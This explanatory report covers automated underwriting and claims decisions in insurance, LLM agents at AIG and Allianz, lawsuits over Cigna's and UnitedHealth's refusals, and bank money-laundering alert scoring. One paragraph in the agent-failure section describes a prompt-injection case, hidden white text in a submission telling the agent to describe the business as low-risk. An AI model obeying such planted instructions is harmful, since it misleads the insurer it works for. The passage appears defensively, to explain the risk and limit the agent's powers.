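Accelerated underwriting lets applicants whose records suggest they are healthy skip the blood and urine tests and the medical examination. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) dates the first US programme to 2012 and most of the others to 2017 and 2018. Seeman and Herzog both work for Munich Re, a reinsurer, which insures other insurers.

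An applicant must first meet limits on age, product and coverage amount. The most common age limit is 60, according to The Actuary's *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis*. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a survey of 27 insurers in autumn 2024, found an average coverage limit of $2.5 million.

Suppose a 35-year-old applies for $500,000 of cover. The insurer looks up her prescriptions, driving record and earlier insurance applications, as all 27 insurers routinely do. More than half also use credit data, at least occasionally. A prescription for insulin would reveal diabetes without a blood test. If nothing looks worrying, the insurer puts her in a price class, such as "preferred non-smoker", and makes an offer. Otherwise it may order the usual tests.

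An underwriter may still review an application that skips the tests. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 US insurers, about 12 per cent of applications qualified for a fully automated decision. Another 47 per cent qualified for an accelerated route that still involved an underwriter, and 41 per cent went through traditional underwriting. The median decision took 7 days with accelerated underwriting and 22 without it.

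The insurers in Munich Re's survey accelerated 11 per cent of cases with no underwriter, but on average they predicted that 49 per cent of their business would need none by 2030. That would be a sharp change, because the overall share of accelerated decisions has barely moved since 2020. Munich Re suggests this is because insurers have extended the programmes to larger policies, which need more checks, and because new data sources reveal more health problems. Some insurers may also limit accelerated offers because applicants conceal things when they expect no tests.

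### Checking the decisions with holdouts and medical records

Insurers audit accelerated decisions in two main ways. In a random holdout, the insurer picks some applicants at random from the accelerated route and asks them to take the usual tests before it decides. In a post-issue audit, the insurer obtains medical records after selling the policy, either a statement from the applicant's doctor or an electronic health record. An underwriter then works out which price class the fuller evidence supports.

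Seeman and Herzog combined audits from 30 programmes, covering more than 33,000 people who applied between 2013 and 2023. The price class assigned by accelerated underwriting matched the audit result in 81 per cent of cases. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* later reported the agreement rates for the two methods separately.

| | Random holdout | Post-issue audit |
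|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision | After the policy starts |
| Main evidence | Laboratory tests and examination | Medical records |
| Same price class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated extra mortality | 12% | 15% |

Insurers use "mortality slippage" to mean the rise in expected death claims that results from putting people in the wrong risk class. If a group of policies would cost $100 million in claims under full underwriting, slippage of 12 per cent means the insurer should expect to pay $112 million.

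Holdouts find more mistakes than medical records do, but the mistakes are less serious on average. Many involve weight or cholesterol and move an applicant by only a class or two. Holdouts are also nine times as likely to find people whom the accelerated process judged too harshly, which offsets some of the cost. Medical records more often reveal an undisclosed illness or drug use that would have led the insurer to decline the applicant.

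The two methods also catch different people. Laboratories test for a by-product of nicotine, while a doctor may not know that a patient smokes. Across the audits, 40 per cent of confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their tobacco use, and they made up about 1.7 per cent of everyone audited. However, an applicant who is hiding something can withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood sample. About 10 per cent of people selected for holdouts did withdraw, according to a 2022 survey that Seeman and Herzog cite, so holdouts probably miss some of the worst cases.

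Estimated slippage was higher for older applicants and lower for larger policies. Seeman and Herzog suggest that larger policies may benefit from stricter data requirements and more review by underwriters, but the customers who buy them may also differ. The audits therefore don't show how much underwriters contribute to the lower slippage.

Better data may help more than moving the cut-offs. Munich Re asked underwriters to reassess more than 800 past files with electronic health records added. The share of cases they could decide without traditional tests rose from 68 to 79 per cent. With the records, 4 per cent of cases also changed from an offer to a decline, and another 8 per cent were referred to an underwriter. Insurers can't get these records for everyone: Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus* reports a release rate of 52 per cent in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2020.

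### How firm the mortality estimates are

About two-thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey estimated their mortality slippage at 6 to 15 per cent. They calculated these figures by reclassifying applicants, not by counting deaths. In *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, Hu and Pickett (2026) show how much such estimates depend on assumptions about people whom only one of the two underwriting methods would accept.

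Suppose that full underwriting would accept 900 of 1,000 applicants. The accelerated process accepts 850 of those 900, along with 30 people whom full underwriting would decline. Count the average mortality of the 900 as 1, and suppose that the people whom full underwriting declines die at four times that rate. (The numbers are invented.)

The uncertain group is the 50 people whom only the accelerated process declines. If they are no riskier than the rest of the 900, average mortality among the 880 people it accepts is

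(850 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 880 = 1.10,

or 10 per cent worse than under full underwriting. But the new data may have revealed real dangers that the old tests missed. If the 50 also die at four times the average rate, they account for 200 of the 900 units of mortality, leaving 700 for the other 850 people. The average among those accepted is then

(700 + 30 × 4) / 880 = 0.93,

or 7 per cent better. The same audit results can therefore support opposite conclusions about the programme.

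A percentage also doesn't show how much money a mistake costs. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a 20-year, $250,000 policy. If the insurer puts him in its best non-smoker class when he belongs in the standard one, its expected death claims rise by only $69 in today's money. If one policy in five had a mistake of that size, the average cost would be about $14 a policy, and the insurer would save money overall if skipping the tests saved more than that. The same mistake costs far more on a large policy for a 60-year-old. Hu and Kocisak recommend comparing dollar costs when the aim is to save on underwriting. When the aim is to sell more policies, they prefer the percentage, which the insurer can weigh against the extra sales.

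Gen Re found that 59 per cent of insurers used random holdouts. Those that could estimate the share of applications they held out put it at about 9 per cent on average. About a fifth of insurers set their prices without any allowance for slippage.

### How an agent handles a commercial submission

Commercial insurers receive much of their information about a business in documents with no standard layout. A broker typically sends an email describing the business, a schedule of its buildings and their values, and earlier insurers' reports of past losses. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* cites AIG's estimate that reviewing a complex submission by hand can take three to four weeks.

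Suppose a broker wants property insurance for a company with 12 warehouses. A language-model agent first extracts facts such as each building's address, value, construction and sprinklers into a table, then checks them against outside data. A flood map may show that two warehouses stand beside a river, or a property register may list a timber frame where the broker's schedule lists brick.

Next, the agent compares the facts with the insurer's guidelines. The insurer might refuse to cover more than $20 million of property in one flood zone, or require sprinklers wherever a customer stores plastics. The agent then drafts a recommendation to quote, decline or ask the broker for more information, with a suggested price and the reasons. Finally, the insurer's system either issues the policy, a step insurers call binding, or refers the submission to an underwriter. Fixed rules on value, location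 and type of business can decide which.

Musselwhite (2026) reports in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* that AIG is testing a system with a similar division of labour. One agent might extract data, another assess the risk against AIG's guidelines and another compare the price with the company's targets. A further agent combines their work. Peter Zaffino, then AIG's chief executive, said that human oversight would remain essential and that staff would be able to intervene in real time.

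### What AIG has automated

AIG introduced AIG Assist in late 2024 for insurance sold to private companies and nonprofits. The tool extracts and organises data from brokers' documents and points out important risks to the underwriter. By late 2025 AIG was using it on all applicable submissions in that business, according to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025* (2025). Underwriters still made the decisions, so a tool can process 100 per cent of submissions even when the straight-through rate is zero.

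Insurance Journal's *AIG* (2025) reports that the tool cut the time to underwrite one of these submissions from three or four weeks to less than a day. The share of submissions that became policies rose from 15 to 20 per cent.

AIG then extended the tool to Lexington, its insurer for unusual or hard-to-place risks. Lexington received 300,000 new submissions in 2024, ten times as many as in 2018, and sold policies on only about 2 per cent of them. Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) reports that submissions had reached more than 370,000 by February 2026. Zaffino said AIG was handling far more submissions than expected without adding staff. In Lexington's mid-sized property business, Musselwhite reports, underwriters quoted on 30 per cent more submissions, took 55 per cent less time to quote and sold about 40 per cent more policies. If the quote and sales figures both count cases, sales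 per quote rose by only about 8 per cent, so most of the growth came from quoting more often.

None of this shows that AIG chose better risks, since an insurer that charges too little will also sell more policies. A fall in the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, would be a clearer sign of better choices. Excluding catastrophes and revisions to older claims, AIG's loss ratio for the first quarter of 2026 was 57.3 per cent, the same as a year earlier, according to a transcript from VectorShift. Its expense ratio, the share that goes on running costs and commissions, fell by 1.2 percentage points. That pattern would fit a tool that saves work without improving decisions, but the figures cover all of AIG's general insurance, so an improvement in one part of it might not show.

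Changes in what AIG sells make the comparison harder still, because they alone could reduce losses. Hemenway (2026), in *AIG Steps Back from NPW Growth Target on Pressure in Some Lines*, reports that Lexington has been moving from large accounts towards small and mid-sized ones because competition has pushed down prices for large accounts.

Some claims also take years to appear. In the second quarter of 2026 AIG set aside another $74 million for US excess casualty claims, mostly from accidents in 2016 and 2023, according to The Motley Fool's *AIG (AIG) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). AIG may not know until the 2030s how well its underwriters chose liability risks with the tool's help. On the same call Eric Andersen, Zaffino's successor, said the tool had helped AIG review more submissions and quote faster, but he did not link it to lower losses.

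In the meantime, a commercial insurer could borrow the life insurers' method by having underwriters assess one per cent of its submissions, or 3,700 files out of 370,000, without seeing the agent's summary. Comparing their decisions with decisions on similar files that went through the tool would quickly show whether the tool changes which risks the insurer accepts and at what price, though not which decisions were right.

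Such a sample should include submissions that the agent ranks low. Coverager's *AIG AI* reports that AIG used the technology to prioritise accounts when it took over the right to renew policies of another insurer, Everest. Accounts at the bottom of such a list may never get a review, as can happen with low-ranked alerts at a bank.

### How agents fail, and what to refer

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) describes an independent test of 13 leading language models as underwriting agents. Experts helped to design the tasks, which involved company-specific knowledge, users who made mistakes and unreliable tools. The models sometimes invented facts even though they had tools to look them up. Performance also fell by up to 20 per cent when the test required a model to succeed every time it repeated a task. An insurer that tries an agent only once on each test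 file may therefore overestimate the agent's reliability. Newer models may do better, but each insurer would still need to measure errors on its own submissions.

An extraction error is especially dangerous when the referral rule uses the extracted figure. Suppose an insurer refers any property worth more than $5 million, and the agent reads $12 million as $1.2 million. The mistake makes the premium too low and also keeps the file from the underwriter who might have noticed it. The insurer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software add up the property values in the schedule, compare the sum with the total in the broker's email, and refer any mismatch.

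Small error rates add up across a submission, as they do across a mortgage's conditions. According to CIO Dive (2024), Zaffino said that data collection and accuracy rates in AIG's early pilots rose from about 75 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If a submission contains ten important facts and errors are independent, 90 per cent accuracy on each fact would leave about 35 per cent of submissions free of errors, compared with 6 per cent at 75 per cent accuracy. The agent could therefore be much better than the old process and still make too many errors to bind policies alone.

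A language-model agent can do more harm by inventing a fact than by leaving it blank. If a property schedule doesn't mention sprinklers, a blank field should trigger a referral, but if the agent fills in "yes", the file won't be referred for that reason. The insurer can require the agent to link every fact to a passage in the documents, use separate software to confirm that the passage exists, and refer the file if a required fact has no source. Someone still has to check a sample of the links, because a real passage may not support the fact linked to it.

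A dishonest applicant could also hide instructions in a submitted document, such as white text on a white background telling the agent to describe the business as low-risk. A language model receives both the insurer's instructions and the documents as text, so it may follow the applicant's instructions as if they came from the insurer. The agent that reads the documents should therefore have no power to bind a policy or change the referral limits. If the insurer detects hidden instructions, it should send the original file to an underwriter, since the agent's summary may already be wrong.

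An agent's stated confidence may be badly calibrated. Suppose it reports 95 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 extracted facts, of which only 850 are correct. A rule that refers anything below 90 per cent would let all 150 errors through. The insurer should instead base the cut-off on the error rates its own audits find at each confidence level. It can also run the agent several times and refer files on which the answers differ. But an agent may misread the same blurred figure every time, so underwriters also need to check a random sample of the files on which every run agrees.

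## Claims paid from photographs, instant payouts and automated refusals

Insurers use software to pay and refuse claims. The insurer loses money if a claim is wrongly paid, but a wrong refusal can leave the customer with a bill. Car and household insurers mostly describe using software to pay claims faster. The main legal disputes over automated refusals involve US health insurers.

### Estimating car damage from photographs

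The driver with the scraped bumper in the earlier example uploads photographs, and the insurer's software estimates the repair cost from them. *Claims AI's safest first win* (Green, 2026) cites the association of US state insurance regulators as saying that insurers already use AI this way.

The software first checks the images and requests a replacement for any that is blurred, too dark or shows the wrong car. Some images are now fabricated, which a quality check alone won't reveal. An image model then identifies each visible part, such as the bumper cover or a headlamp, and classifies its damage by type and severity.

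Next comes the choice between repairing a part and replacing it. Suppose the bumper cover has a crack near one of its mounting points.

| | Repair | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| New part | $0 | $700 |
| Labour at $80 an hour | $480 | $200 |
| Painting | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $980 | $1,400 |

A deep scratch would justify the repair, but a crack there probably requires a new part. If the software classifies the crack as a scratch, its estimate is $420 too low. It also has to find the correct part for the model and year, the usual time for the job and the local labour rate. Finally, it compares the total with the insurer's limit for automatic payment ($2,500 in the earlier example) and pays the $1,400.

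Photographs show only the outside of the car. When the repair shop removes the bumper, it may find a bent reinforcement bar and a damaged sensor that cost another $1,300 to fix. The shop then asks the insurer for a supplement, an addition to the original estimate. The claim now totals $2,700, so under the insurer's rule it should have gone to an adjuster. The insurer could catch some of these claims earlier by referring any claim where the car has sensors behind the damaged part or uneven gaps between its panels.

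Supplements are an incomplete measure of accuracy, because shops request them only when an estimate is too low. Suppose half of all estimates are $400 too high and the other half $400 too low. The average error is zero, but if the insurer pays supplements on the low ones and never recovers the excess on the high ones, it overpays by an average of $200 a claim. Supplements also miss hidden damage when the insurer pays the driver in cash and the driver leaves the car unrepaired, because nobody takes it apart.

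Insurers and software vendors hold most of the data needed to compare photo estimates with final bills, so outsiders have little independent evidence of how accurate the estimates are. An insurer can check its own estimates by sending a random sample of cars for a full inspection, including some whose owners would otherwise take cash.

### Paying small claims without a review

The German insurer Allianz fully automated 49.7 per cent of its pet claims in Germany in 2025, compared with 55 per cent of all claims at Lemonade. Allianz paid simple pet claims within a few hours. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads the customer's invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. It refers uncertain cases to staff.

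Paying small claims automatically can make sense even when some of them are invalid. Suppose a review costs $40 and an adjuster catches 60 per cent of invalid claims. Reviewing a $250 claim saves an average of $150 if the claim is invalid and nothing if it is valid, so the review is worth doing only when more than 27 per cent of such claims are invalid. For a $2,500 claim, the threshold is 2.7 per cent. This calculation leaves out deterrence. Customers may submit more invalid claims once they realise that nobody checks the small ones, but reviewing a few at random would preserve some of the deterrent.

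Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum, without assessing damage, when a measured event passes a set level. For example, a policy might pay $5,000 if the nearest weather station records a gust above 150 kilometres an hour. The insurer needs only the reading, so it can pay everyone affected within days. But the payout may not match the loss, which insurers call basis risk. A customer could lose a roof and get nothing because the station recorded 148, or have no damage and get $5,000 because it recorded 152. An adjuster cannot correct this afterwards because the cut-off is part of the contract, so the insurer has to reduce the risk beforehand by using closer weather stations or paying smaller sums at lower wind speeds.

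### Allianz's agents for spoiled food

Storms in Australia often cut the power, and home insurers then receive many small claims for spoiled food. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo, a group of seven software agents that process these claims when they are under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a customer who claims $250 after a 20-hour power cut.

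A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, and the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim. The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent works out the amount. The audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes.

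Allianz reports that Nemo cut the time to process and settle these claims by 80 per cent. It first said that a claim could previously take four days or more, but in March 2026 it reported a fall from about seven days to less than one. Food claims took days because they waited while the claims team dealt with more serious storm damage. The agents now finish in minutes, so most of the remaining hours are probably spent waiting for the employee or the payment.

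Allianz says it never automates the payout decision in Nemo, so Nemo's straight-through rate is zero. The company does not treat all small claims this way, since it fully automates many German pet claims. A quick check by an employee can still be worthwhile. Two minutes at $60 an hour costs $2, and if the employee caught 60 per cent of invalid claims, the check would pay for itself once 1.3 per cent of $250 claims were invalid. However, an employee who spends two minutes on a summary may catch far less than 60 per cent.

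Allianz's March 2026 account adds that experienced claims handlers review possible rejections and that employees learn to challenge the agents' recommendations. Neither account gives an error rate or the share of recommendations that employees change.

### Leaving decisions to adjusters

Many in the industry would not automate claims any further than Nemo does. Rob Galbraith, a former insurance innovation leader whom Green interviewed, thinks AI should assemble the evidence for a claim and leave the decision to the adjuster. An adjuster may have to gather facts from 8 to 12 sources before assessing a claim, and software can collect them faster. Davis (2026) reports the same preference in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*.

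This division makes the most sense for refusals and for large or disputed claims, where a mistake is expensive and the reasons matter to the customer. It makes less sense for a $60 vet's bill, since an adjuster's time may cost nearly as much as the claim. It also treats preparing a file and deciding a claim as separate jobs. If a summary of a 300-page medical file leaves out an earlier injury, an adjuster who reads only the summary will probably pay the wrong amount.

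Adjusters complain of this kind of error. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) describes an analysis by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Among claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI, 98 per cent were negative, the highest share of any occupation it examined. Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer, said its intake software often put claims in the wrong category and wrote faulty summaries. Adjusters then had to transfer the files and correct the mistakes. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, said that a smudge on a lawyer's document can cause a model to generate text that is not in the document.

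The 98 per cent is a share of reviews, not of adjusters, and people who are content with a tool have less reason to mention it. That bias affects every occupation, so it doesn't explain why adjusters ranked worst. Adjusters' fear for their jobs might explain it. Official US figures show that employment in the field fell 21 per cent between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor's economist said criticism of AI often rises when workers worry about losing their jobs.

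Managers and adjusters could also both be right about the same tool. Suppose intake software handles 1,000 claims a day and saves call staff six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. If it misclassifies 10 per cent of the claims and each mistake takes an adjuster half an hour to fix, the adjusters lose 50 hours. The company still saves 50 hours overall, but the adjusters see only the extra work. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the time spent on corrections would equal the time saved.

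### Cigna's PxDx refusals

The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills after treatment. Its software compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis codes. If the combination is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a refusal because the treatment was not medically necessary.

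In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

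Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency, but on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Most patients don't appeal. In one document Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 20,000 of them wrongly, and 5 per cent of patients appeal whether or not the refusal was right. If all the justified appeals succeed and the rest fail, the insurer reverses 1,000 refusals. It could truthfully report that it reversed only 1 per cent of its refusals, although 20 per cent were wrong.

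Cheaper refusals also make smaller claims worth refusing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected the change to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. That would not have covered an ordinary review, but refusing the claims was worthwhile once a doctor could refuse dozens in seconds.

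Cigna responded that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. A doctor's office can correct a code and resubmit the claim, and patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill. Cigna said its clients, such as employers, keep the savings. It also said doctors review mismatched claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

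The 94 per cent figure is compatible with the reported refusals. If the other 6 per cent came to 300,000 claims, PxDx would have checked five million claims in two months. A high rate of automatic payment is therefore little evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the rest.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor who sees only two codes has little to judge, because the coverage policy already lists which diagnoses justify a test and a longer look at the codes would rarely change the answer. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, even though the refusal letter presents the decision as a medical one. Underwriters improved on lending software when they had information the software lacked, and a medical director would similarly need the patient's file. In van Terheyden's case, the outside reviewer looked at the medical record and reached the opposite conclusion. Cigna could ask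 the patient's doctor to correct a simple coding error before refusing the claim.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits in its answer to the complaint (Cigna, 2025) that it has used the process to determine whether services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

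In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some patients proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he said that a process in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's wording. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

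By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients in a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In the case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, patients allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care after hospital stays. The patients were in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare cover mainly to older people. UnitedHealth's naviHealth business used the tool, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth says the allegation rests on a "faulty premise"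 because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

The surviving claims depend on promises in UnitedHealth's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients can argue that relying on software broke the contract. Federal law blocked several of their other claims, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

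Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* reports findings by Senate staff that UnitedHealthcare, the company's insurance arm, denied a rising share of requests for post-hospital care, from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company said the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require closer scrutiny of this care.

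These figures can't show that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover requests for admission to nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but UnitedHealth gave the court evidence that naviHealth uses the tool only for nursing facilities. The company was also automating other parts of the process. The lawsuit also concerns notices that end cover during a stay, which a denial rate for admissions would not count. A better test would compare similar nursing-facility patients before and after the tool arrived, and check how often staff ended cover on the date the tool predicted.

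The plaintiffs may soon have some of the evidence for that. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The court did not require the source code, but it did order the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the doctors and care coordinators who made recommendations. Those records could show whether reviewers who were formally free to disagree with a prediction were penalised for doing so.

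*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and sets December 2027 as the trial-ready date. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence based on the doctrine that courts should not second-guess rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) that this request came more than a year too late. In July, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about its refusals to cover post-hospital care.

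### How nominal review appears in the data

Review is nominal when a person signs a decision without really examining the case. The easiest sign to check is the time spent on each case. The Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 working days of seven and a half hours, each claim would have received about nine seconds. At five minutes a claim, the work would have required about 34 doctors.

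An average review time can mislead in either direction. Reviewers who spend two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99 also average 1.2 seconds per claim. An insurer should look at the time spent on each case, whether the reviewer opened the file, and how many decisions were recorded in the same second. A long time on screen is weak evidence of review by itself, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

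Another sign is that reviewers almost never disagree with the software, though this could also mean that the software is nearly always right. The insurer can check by having independent doctors review the full files for a random sample of the refusals it sent. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 proposed refusals in a month and overturn 20, and the doctors find that 24 of 300 sampled refusals, or 8 per cent, were wrong. Then about 800 of the refusals sent that month were probably wrong, and the reviewers caught only 20 others. Allowing for chance in the sample, they caught fewer than 4 per cent of the mistakes.

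Insurers can also test reviewers by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer approves 45 of 50 plainly wrong refusals, the review is catching few errors, however long it takes. The invented cases need to look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

Comparing the software's recommendations with final decisions does not work as a substitute. Allianz uses dashboards to compare its software agents' outputs with actual claim outcomes, which can reveal errors if employees or later evidence correct them. But if employees accept every recommendation, the dashboard will show perfect agreement even if some were wrong.

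## Scoring, suppressing and closing money-laundering alerts

When a bank's software closes a money-laundering alert, or never raises one, usually nobody outside the bank finds out, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses a claim gets a letter and can appeal. A bank that uses scores to save its analysts work therefore needs a way to check what the scores miss. U.S. Bank had such a check but stopped using it when the results were bad.

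### From a monitoring rule to a report

Suppose a rule flags any personal account that receives more than $20,000 in a week and sends most of it on within two days. On 3 March it raises an alert on a student's account. An analyst reads the alert on 20 March, finds no innocent explanation and opens a case covering the customer's other alerts and any related accounts. On 2 April an investigator concludes that the activity is suspicious. The 30-day filing period starts only then, so the bank must file by 2 May, about two months after the alert.

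The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank quotes the rule that a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the rule without ever looking at the transaction.

Most alerts never lead to a report. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) uses data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, which has the same stages. The test sample from the second half of 2016 included 2,557 transactions that had raised alerts. Staff cleared 2,186 of them after a simple check. The other 371 became cases, and 147 of those ended in a report, or roughly one alert in 17. The researchers had removed many related alerts, so these are not the bank's exact rates.

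### Four uses of a score

A score estimates how likely an alert or a customer is to prove suspicious. Banks can use it in four ways, and a low score has a different effect in each.

| Use of the score | Effect of a low score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Analysts read the alert later | If there are too few analysts, they never read it |
| Delaying an alert | The bank waits to see what the customer does next | The money leaves in the meantime |
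| Closing an alert | Nobody reads it | A wrong closure stays hidden |
| Raising new alerts | The score raises no alert | If the bank has dropped its rules, nothing else will flag the customer |

OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses a model to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The model sometimes flags an account before much money has passed through it. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts can watch such an account for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alert, because clearer signs often appear in that time.

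*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a regional bank that uses two scoring models. One ranks the alerts that the bank's existing system raises. The other gives customers a risk score from 0 to 1, based partly on their links to other people, to find criminals whom the rules would miss.

When a bank closes an alert automatically, it still has a record, so analysts can later read a random sample of closed alerts. If the bank sets its system so that the alert never appears, it has nothing to sample unless it looks below the cut-off.

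### Why past reports are imperfect training labels

A bank needs past examples marked as suspicious or innocent to train a scoring model, and it usually takes them from its own reports. These reports record suspicion rather than proven crime, so Jullum and colleagues trained their model to predict which transactions the bank would report.

A model trained this way copies the investigators' mistakes. If they closed alerts on a type of laundering they did not recognise, the model will give similar activity low scores. It can also copy their prejudices. DNB's model used the nationality, sex and age group of senders and recipients, so if investigators had been quicker to report foreigners, foreign customers would have got higher scores. The model also used the share of a customer's past transactions that had led to alerts and reports, so one mistaken suspicion could make the next more likely.

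Activity that never raised an alert is a larger problem. Suppose 1,000 accounts at a bank are laundering money. The bank's rules flag 300 of them and analysts report 240. The other 760 may enter the training data as innocent. A model that finds 95 per cent of the reported accounts finds 228, less than a quarter of the laundering accounts. It may also find some of the others, but those would be false alarms according to the bank's records.

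A bank can't solve this by leaving out the examples marked innocent. When Jullum and colleagues trained a model without the alerts that investigators had closed, it became much worse at picking out reported transactions, because closed alerts resemble them more closely than ordinary transactions do. A model trained without ordinary transactions ranked alerts about as well as the model trained on everything. But investigators using it would have had to check 45 per cent of the whole test sample to find 95 per cent of the reported transactions, compared with 32 per cent for the model trained on everything.

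### Testing below the threshold

Below-threshold testing gives a bank some evidence about activity that does not trigger alerts. Investigators sample activity that fell just short of the alert threshold and review it as if it had raised an alert.

Suppose the rule in the earlier example ignored 400 accounts that received between $15,000 and $20,000 in a week and sent most of it on. Investigators review 100 of these accounts and file reports on 10. The rule is probably missing about 40 reportable accounts, and the bank has to decide whether finding them is worth reviewing all 400. The test doesn't cover accounts that received $3,000, which a different kind of criminal may be using.

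### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank ran tests like this from 2007 until April 2012. Its monitoring software had two main tools. One, called Security Blanket, scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 rules, which the bank called queries.

The bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, on the software vendor's advice. The Justice Department's complaint says the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) says the bank also capped the six queries that raised the most alerts.

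The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee noted that the number of query alerts staff worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more reviews.

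Another setting, the 90-day rule, stopped the queries from generating another alert on an account for 90 days after the first, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three queries found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The Justice Department gives a figure of up to 6,000 for 2013.

The bank also did not examine all the alerts it raised. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice. The bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

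In November 2011, bank staff concluded that, on average, half of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year in tests of transactions below the alert thresholds had led to a suspicious activity report. The Justice Department puts the range at 30 to 80 per cent. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing a problem it was not fixing.

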